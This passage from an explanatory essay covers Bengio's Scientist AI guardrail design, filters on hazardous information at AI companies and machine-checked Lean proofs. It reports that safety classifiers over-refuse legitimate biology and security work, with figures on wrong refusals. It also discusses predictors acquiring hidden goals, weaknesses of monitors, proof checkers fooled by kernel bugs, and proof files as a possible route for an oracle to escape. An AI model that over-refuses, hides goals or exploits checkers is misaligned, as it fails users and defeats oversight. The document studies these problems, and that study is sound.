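Whenever a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the record. The Predictor is therefore trained on factual statements even in fields with few direct measurements. Bengio's team expect facts to explain most of the records, because one fact, such as "the drug works", can account for articles in many languages as well as patients' records, but they treat this as an assumption that developers should test. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

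### Training without a stake in the outcome

Under the central training rule, which Bengio's team call consequence invariance, nothing may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Developers fix the dataset before training begins and score the Predictor only on how far its answers are from the posterior for that dataset. They use the same data to choose between saved versions. If the town later floods, a future Predictor may learn from the flood as an ordinary record, but developers may not use the flood to reward the present one. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, still earns rewards after deployment, though only for answers nobody reads.

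The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, operators can ask how likely a bank run would be if the system published a forecast of 10 per cent. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run. Separate code called the scaffold then chooses among them by a rule that people must write and can inspect, such as picking the forecast with the least predicted harm.

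Accuracy alone doesn't stop a predictor from steering events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives an example, simplified here. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right every second. The Predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and publishing any figure between 25 and 75 per cent makes that figure the true probability. The Predictor could publish 75 per cent whenever the marker is below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, and together the forecasts would keep the marker near 5.

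The formal definition of consequence invariance rules this out. Take any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and call it σ. If the question changes to match the swap, the answer must stay the same:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

On the number line, σ swaps left and right, so a Predictor that publishes 75 per cent at −3 must publish 25 per cent at +3 and 50 per cent at 0. The Predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule because it publishes 75 per cent at all three points. One that steers towards 0 follows it, because 0 is its own mirror image. How much the rule protects depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, but Bengio's team do not analyse this.

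They prove that the exact posterior has this property. An imperfectly trained network probably won't have it, so they require the training process to treat swapped futures alike. They concede that this would be difficult to confirm from a system's answers alone.

### Withholding answers that raise the risk of harm

An honest Predictor would estimate whether a mutation makes a virus more contagious as accurately as it estimates the risk of a flood. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it therefore asks the Predictor what the release would do. The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as "an engineered microbe kills more than a million people within ten years". If p₁ is the probability of H when the system releases the answer and p₀ is the probability when it doesn't, the guardrail withholds the answer if

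ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

The left side is the increase in the log-odds of H, and α is a threshold for which the paper gives no value. As an illustration, α = 0.1 would let the odds of H rise by about a tenth. Suppose H has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the system gives no answer. If an answer about the mutation would raise this to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by 0.69, so the system returns "no prediction". An answer about a vaccine that would raise the probability to only 1.05 in 1,000 increases the log-odds by 0.049, and the system releases it.

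Each answer like the last one passes the test, but twenty of them could together multiply the odds of H by about 2.7. A second limit, A_safe, therefore caps the total increase over the whole deployment. The team leaves how to divide that allowance among individual answers for later work.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Withholding a flood warning may be unsafe, and in the earlier bank example, silence revealed that the bank would fail.

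Somebody has to define H, as with "disruptive" in the Oxford caveat. Bengio's team concede that a definition that held up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect one is enough because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But if a separate program searches for answers that get past the guardrail, it will tend to find the gaps in the definition.

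### The safety bound

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so it always produces an imperfect Predictor. Bengio's team call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole deployment. Their main theorem limits the chance of getting one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both quantities depend on grouping all possible Predictors by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a group. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

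After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall share is an average over the groups, so it can't exceed that bound either. This proves the theorem, but the theorem is only reassuring if C_bad and R_shell are both small, and nobody can compute either one directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that great harm takes many errors that fit together. The paper imagines a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

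0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio's team offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network are often far from independent. A single mistaken rule, such as treating friendly messages as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one in a million randomly drawn Predictors within some group were dangerous because of such a rule, R_shell would be at least one in a million. Bengio's team acknowledge in the paper's appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors coincide with common differences between Predictors of similar loss.

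The team argue that C_bad should be small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would guide training towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does favour. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among trained networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

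The wider safety argument relies on these assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are very rare among random Predictors with similar loss.
- Training doesn't make them much more common.
- No signal from the consequences of its answers enters the Predictor's training, and the scaffold follows explicit, audited rules.
- Nobody has shaped the prior or the data to steer the Predictor's answers.
- A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the total risk below A_safe.

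The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. A Predictor trained on the records of 1930 would have had little reason to suspect that the new CFC refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, so it could have honestly recommended them and still counted as safe.

Bengio's team exclude isolated honest errors, which result from too little data or computing power. They also exclude misuse by people, the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. Misuse is a large exclusion, given that Bengio told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a small group using AI to seize power is now probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

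### The diamond in the vault

A model may internally represent facts that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call this latent knowledge, and Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem of eliciting it in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its operators watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the camera's picture still looks normal. A model that can predict this picture may have represented both the theft and the photograph internally, and the operators want its answers to reveal both.

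Developers could train the model to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" on 1,000 cases where people know the truth. But two policies would get all 1,000 right. One reports whether the diamond is there, and the other reports what a person watching the screen would believe. Their answers differ only when what's on the screen misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer for training.

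Scientist AI turns the two policies into different questions. After the theft, the Predictor should assign a probability near 1 to the claim "A guard watching the screen would say the diamond is there" and a probability near 0 to the factual statement "The diamond is in the vault". It has to learn what the factual statement means from all the records that statement helps explain, such as a reading from a scale under the diamond or a later sale by the thief. The Explainer must also state the reasons it relies on, and the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons feed into the final answer. Invented reasons that don't support the answer should therefore increase the loss.

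But the model could take "The diamond is in the vault" to mean "All the evidence that people could gather shows a diamond in the vault". Records of thefts that people discovered later would count against this reading. But if no record would ever reveal a theft, both readings fit the data equally well. Bengio's team expect the model to adopt the ordinary meaning because it gives the shorter explanation. This is plausible for diamonds, which people describe in many ways, but less so for concepts that only a superintelligent system would need. ARC wants a way to ensure that training produces the honest policy, but the design relies on an assumption for this.

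The team concede that the network may also contain beliefs the Explainer can't put into words. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and this is enough for safety. Withholding does little harm if the Predictor puts the chance that the diamond is in the vault at 50 per cent, because the operators will go and look, but they won't if it puts the chance at 99 per cent. Bengio's team prove that such unjustified confidence becomes very rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions operators ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption.

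### Whether a good predictor stays free of goals

A system that becomes very good at prediction may still develop a goal. It might aim for accuracy and then try to make the world easier to predict, as Bostrom's oracle tried to get easier questions. Bengio's team reply that training doesn't reward this, and that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the Explainer's statements or in a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare. This reply depends on R_shell and C_bad being small. Errors confined to questions that rarely come up in training would add almost nothing to the loss, so the loss could be low even if the system made them.

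*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay on the original proposal, argues that the system's answers could reintroduce goals. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent. The 2026 Predictor only returns probabilities, and the guardrail might stop a dangerous plan. But if a scaffold proposes plans and picks the one most likely to cure cancer, it may still choose one that involves building an agent.

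The essay also argues that a system can't learn causes without acting. For example, records may show that towns with high walls flood more often, because people build high walls where rivers flood. Someone who raised the walls of randomly chosen towns would find that walls don't cause floods. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's author answered that a system relying on this would only index what people already know. The objection seems too strong, because the training data can include past experiments, and operators can add the result of a new one to x. But somebody else still has to choose and carry out the experiments, which may be slower.

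Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the world wants agents, and Bengio replied that the Predictor can serve as the basis for one. A program can use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. Bengio said he was working on similar guarantees for such agents, which the 2026 theorem doesn't cover.

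Isolated errors matter much more when a program chooses among many actions. Suppose the Predictor rates one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe. If the program considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass, and the program may choose one of them if that plan appears to give the best result. These errors require no deception or coordination, so they are among the honest errors that the theorem excludes. Similarly, a town that picks the highest-rated of a million wall designs may pick one that the Predictor greatly overrates.

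### Cost, timing and evidence

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Its cost therefore rises with that of the most advanced models. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026 and would need billions for a model at that scale. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, which is still far less than it needs. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

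Bengio argues that developers could keep most of their current techniques and data, changing mainly the training objective and the data's format. But the safety argument requires a Predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to pay for a full training run.

Bengio also thinks that a system trained to model the truth might be more capable than today's models. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, the companies would be investing in the approach. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The critical essay predicts that Scientist AI will always lag behind systems that are allowed to explore on their own. No one has tested either prediction with a full-scale Predictor.

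Scientist AI may also arrive too late, as Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin. He said success was not guaranteed, but he considers even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable and sees no better path. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it is not evidence that the method will work.

The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves the empirical tests to future work. LawZero has published a study of whether language models can detect certain kinds of interference with their internal activity, but that study tests existing models, not Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

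Some of the tests Bengio's team proposes don't require operators to know the right answer. Operators could ask about the same claim in different words or languages, or about a statement and its opposite. If a Predictor gave "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" a probability of 0.8 each, at least one answer would be wrong.

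## Questions that deployed models may not answer

Scientist AI's guardrail would withhold a true answer if releasing it made a disaster more likely, but no working product uses it yet. AI companies already withhold true answers from most of their customers, using simpler tools. For example, a correct explanation of how to break into a hospital's computers is dangerous because someone could use it to do so.

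### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) counts true information as a hazard if it "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", even before it has spread. He doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge, so a developer can't decide what to block from the definition alone.

The clearest case is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. A capable physicist who has the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and just learning that somebody has succeeded can help an imitator. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone points out which of many published facts is the most dangerous and so saves an adversary a long search. A model that picks out the most potent method from a thousand papers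 does this without adding any new facts, which weakens the common defence that a model only repeats what is already on the internet.

### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable is open to the public. Mythos has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

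Fable's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged exchange, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the user still gets a reply, but from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic reports that Fable therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability. With the safeguards off, Fable wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts against a version of Firefox without some of its usual defences.

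Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists what triggers the filter. Users may ask Fable to look for flaws in source code, but not to develop exploits, run penetration tests (authorised break-ins that test a system's defences) or scan compiled programs for flaws. In biology, most elementary and medical questions now pass the filter, while questions about research and development go to an Opus model.

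The biology limits follow from two thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold, though it can't be fully confident of this, and judges that the model hasn't crossed the second.

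One reason for the second judgement is that the model's plans contained errors that took expertise to catch. Testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. Those who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while the others carried them forward. An attacker who can't find an answer may also be unable to recognise a wrong one. The difficulty of checking answers, which endangers honest operators, therefore gives some protection against attackers, though this protection shrinks as models make fewer mistakes.

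### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the first time it has given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

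At its September launch, the general version of GPT-6 Astra helped with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses separate classifiers to detect what that training misses. Accounts that the company considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more kinds of requests.

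The first exemptions went to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group was responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government, but the company declined to name the organisations. Approved defenders were to receive exemptions later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned everyone else that the checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

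### How many harmless questions a filter blocks

Suppose that 10 of every million questions are harmful. A filter catches 99 per cent of them but also blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest:

Harmful questions blocked: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Harmless questions blocked: 0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000

The filter correctly classifies at least 99 per cent of harmful questions and at least 99 per cent of harmless ones. But harmless questions are about 100,000 times as common, so only about one in 500 of the questions it blocks is harmful.

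The filter may still be worthwhile. It wrongly refuses about 505 questions for each harmful one it stops. If each wrong refusal takes up two hours of a researcher's time, stopping one harmful question takes about 1,010 hours, or roughly half a working year. That is worthwhile if the answer would have helped to start an epidemic, but not if the asker could have found it in a textbook. Having a weaker model answer the refused questions reduces the time lost. The lost time isn't spread evenly, because a virologist may run into the filter every day and a historian may never run into it.

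A second classifier that re-examines the blocked questions can greatly reduce the errors. If it releases 90 per cent of the harmless questions and keeps 99 per cent of the harmful ones blocked, about 500 harmless questions and 9.8 harmful ones remain, so one blocked question in 52 is harmful.

A refusal can reveal information, as the oracle's silence about the bank did. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A more precise filter has the drawback of making that inference more reliable, because it blocks fewer harmless questions.

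### Scientists whose questions the filters refused

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic said at the launch that its safeguards across all subjects intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the rate for biologists would have been higher. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

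In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology questions to block, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The classifier still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable for their work.

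An exercise run by Anthropic gives some idea of what users lose when safeguards block a model's answers. Five teams used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise was small, and nobody carried out the plans. It also shows why the company is cautious, since a model that makes up for missing expertise in crop protection may do the same for an attacker.

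Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers were also getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's newer filter to interrupt programmers about 60 per cent less often per session than the old one. The filters even interrupted some tasks when Anthropic tested Fable 5 on routine business workflows.

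Nearly all of these figures come from the developers, and most are percentage reductions, which don't show how many scientists still get refusals. The figures also cover only mistaken refusals, such as when a classifier blocks a question about flu symptoms. Better training can correct those mistakes. But a classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus has applied its rules correctly, so a more accurate classifier would still block it unless Anthropic narrows the rules or exempts the researcher.

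### Judging the question, the answer or the asker

A caveat in the Oxford paper let the oracle decide which answers were too disruptive. Developers now write the rules themselves, but they still have to choose what to apply them to.

If operators judge the question, they can stop it before the model produces anything dangerous, but the wording may reveal little about the purpose. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner might ask the same question about those parts.

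Checking a model's answers catches some hazards that checking the questions misses. Two programmers may both ask why a program crashes, and one reply may explain the fault while the other contains a working exploit. An answer can also be hazardous even if the user meant no harm. Anthropic's biology classifiers therefore check both requests and replies, but they are smaller than the model they monitor. If the model designs a new molecule, a weaker classifier may not recognise that the molecule is toxic. The classifier can still recognise that the conversation is about designing molecules, which is an argument for blocking the whole subject, though doing so has the cost described above.

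The third option is to judge the asker, because the same exploit is useful to a bank's security team and to a thief. It also helps that some groups ask harmful questions far more often than others. Suppose that one in 100 questions from accounts with a record of abuse is harmful. Out of 10,000 such questions, the same filter would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked questions would be harmful. If vetted professionals ask one harmful question in ten million, only about one blocked question in 50,000 would be harmful. It makes sense to tighten the filter for the first group and loosen it for the second, unless answering a rare harmful question from an expert would do far more damage.

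Anthropic now has three levels of exemption for security work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks, with the safeguards set for different users:

| Access | Who qualifies | Security work allowed | Attempts blocked (of 50) | Attempts completed |
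|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Code review, finding flaws in one's own source code | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigating incidents and analysing malicious software | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Government and company test teams, but no individuals | Also authorised break-ins and simulated attacks | 0 | 34 |

The 46 blocks under Defense Access were correct, because that level doesn't cover simulated attacks. The test shows that Anthropic can adjust one model to the user's level of access, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic gives access to the right people. A third exemption, Specialized Access, is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. Even vetted users face restrictions, such as the one that stops Red Team members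 from deploying ransomware.

Partners in an earlier Anthropic programme had this kind of access, and between April and July 2026 they used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Each vulnerability is a data hazard, but repairing it removes most of the danger. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, which is one reason to open access to biological capabilities more slowly. By September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its life-sciences programme, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that time.

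Vetting favours people with an institution behind them. An independent researcher, however skilled, can apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although it plans to let eligible companies keep the records on servers they control. Approval doesn't rule out misuse, since a vetted employee can turn dishonest or lose a password.

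These limits don't apply to models that other people build. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used specialised genome models to design 16 working viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, but fairly small models of this kind can also design toxins. The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon, and recommends adding others, such as screening the materials a weapon requires. Companies that make DNA to order already screen for dangerous sequences, and can do so without knowing which model, if any, designed them.

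## The machine-checked proofs of 2026

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can often show that an answer is correct, which a filter that blocks dangerous answers can't do. In 2026, mathematicians came to depend on proof assistants to check results that no person had followed from beginning to end.

The best known is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a collection of files written in the language of the proof assistant Lean, but no paper that a mathematician could read. The collection has 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading one line a second without sleeping would take about 200 days.

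### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result while trying. Alpöge's own work with Claude began in earnest on 6 October and reached its final form on 16 November.

Alpöge chose the approach, which started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about number systems in which arithmetic wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Stepanov limited how many solutions certain equations can have by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated at least ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Stepanov took derivatives to confirm that the zeros repeat, but this technique from calculus doesn't work for whole numbers.

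Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that when he had to decide how long to make the chain, Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. If X were a million, the chain would have 1,000 links.

Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He has a limited grasp of some of the mathematics it used, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, a large family of symmetrical functions. His account of Claude's parts of the argument relies on a machine-written summary, and Hindustan Times quoted his warning that it "might make zero sense".

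The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to Riemann's and control how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. The method doesn't settle the broader versions of the hypothesis, which concern other functions.

Alpöge said he released only the code because a full written version would be unreadable, and he described a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. IBTimes Australia later reported that he had apologised for a joke about that figure, so the page count is unreliable, but anyone can download the code and count its lines.

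### What a proof assistant does

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a = 2k and b = 2m, then

a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

In Lean, the author can write a short command telling the software to work out the algebra. A large part of Lean called the elaborator expands the command into a complete list of steps: replace a with 2k, replace b with 2m, take out the factor 2. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that each step follows one of a few fixed rules. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type, so this check resembles the one a compiler uses to reject a program that adds a number to a word.

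Neither the AI nor the elaborator has to be trustworthy. If either produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects the proof, and the operators lose only time. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

Claude is a statistical model that nobody can inspect rule by rule, whereas the kernel follows explicit rules, gives the same result every time and is short enough for a specialist to read. Other programmers can write kernels for the same logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* pointed out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

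Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed a similar division of labour in their 2017 paper on theorem proving and oracle AI. They regarded computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems are fast but can make mistakes. For example, one that simplifies √(x²) to x gives the wrong answer for x = −3, because √9 is 3. Sarma and Hay recommended connecting them to theorem provers, so that one program finds an answer and another checks it. In Alpöge's case, a language model replaced the algebra system. It could search far more widely, but its answers still had to pass the same kind of check.

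### The checks of 21 November

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about such proofs nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four in their joint statement, which the Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative backed.

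Alpöge proved a statement that others had already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind it. In ordinary language, the statement is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts had settled the formal wording before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one.

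Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. Compiling a stranger's proof carries a risk because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude. He put the files in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete everything on his machine. His machine then ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

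An obvious way for an oracle to escape would be through a proof that its operators had to run. The people checking the Riemann proof therefore ran the independent checkers on an inert export, a file that lists the steps of the proof but can't run anything. Somebody still had to compile the original files to make the export. According to Xataka, an isolated rebuild at MIT produced a file identical byte for byte.

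Volunteers then wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This comparison guards against redefined terms. An author could define a "zeta function" that is never zero, which would make a theorem about its zeros trivially true.

Lean also allows an author to declare an axiom, which later steps can use without proof, so someone who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and that the word "sorry" in a file marks a step the author skipped. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the MIT checks, found only Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which the joint statement didn't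 certify.

Finally, several checkers examined the exported proof. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three, according to HeadTopics. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and another checker used on the proof, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

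### A false proof that passed two checkers

A recent reason for using so many checkers was that Lean had accepted an invalid proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains what had happened. A bug let part of the proof escape the kernel's checks, so the kernel could accept a proof of a false statement. In Lean's logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so the same trick could have proved the Collatz conjecture as well as refuting it. De Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

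The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. The chance that a false proof will pass two checkers isn't simply the chance that both contain a serious bug, because the system that writes the proof may search for whatever the checkers accept. If each checker has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a bug, and the bugs are independent, the chance that both contain one is one in 10,000. In this proof, an expression that the old nanoda accepted was in exactly the place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

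The two implementations still gave some protection, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each. lean4lean would have added no protection, because the faulty part of its design was copied from the official kernel. The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron are stronger evidence than acceptance by another similar program, though operators still have to trust the hardware that runs the two programs.

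### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't help operators who state their question badly. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with nothing below zero, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose somebody wants to know whether √2 is a fraction. It would be one if there were positive whole numbers x and y with x² = 2y². The person rearranges this as

x² − 2y² = 0

and asks for a proof that two such natural numbers exist. The machine returns x = 1 and y = 1. The left side is then 1 − 2, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the kernel accepts the proof. But √2 is not a fraction. The operators could have avoided the error by writing x² = 2y², or by using the integers, which include negative numbers.

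Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, because its functions must return a value for every input. The statement "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is therefore true, with x = 0. These conventions don't make the logic inconsistent, and library theorems that would fail for a zero denominator exclude it.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes s = 1 for a similar reason. The zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib has to assign one, and it assigns about −0.98. If that value had been 0 and the statement had not excluded s = 1, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

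A statement can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number smaller than 0 is prime.

Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ can't equal cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. His version compiles and looks right, but it omits the word "positive", so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Nobody could prove this version, but a machine asked to settle the theorem could return a valid but useless disproof, just as a machine asked to factor 8051 could answer 1 × 8051.

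When Claude produced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, people at Anthropic wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote everything else in eleven days, including all the intermediate statements. The operators could check the goal themselves, and a mistake in an intermediate statement could only have made the proof fail.

Other problems need far longer definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were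 correct was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But a successful proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

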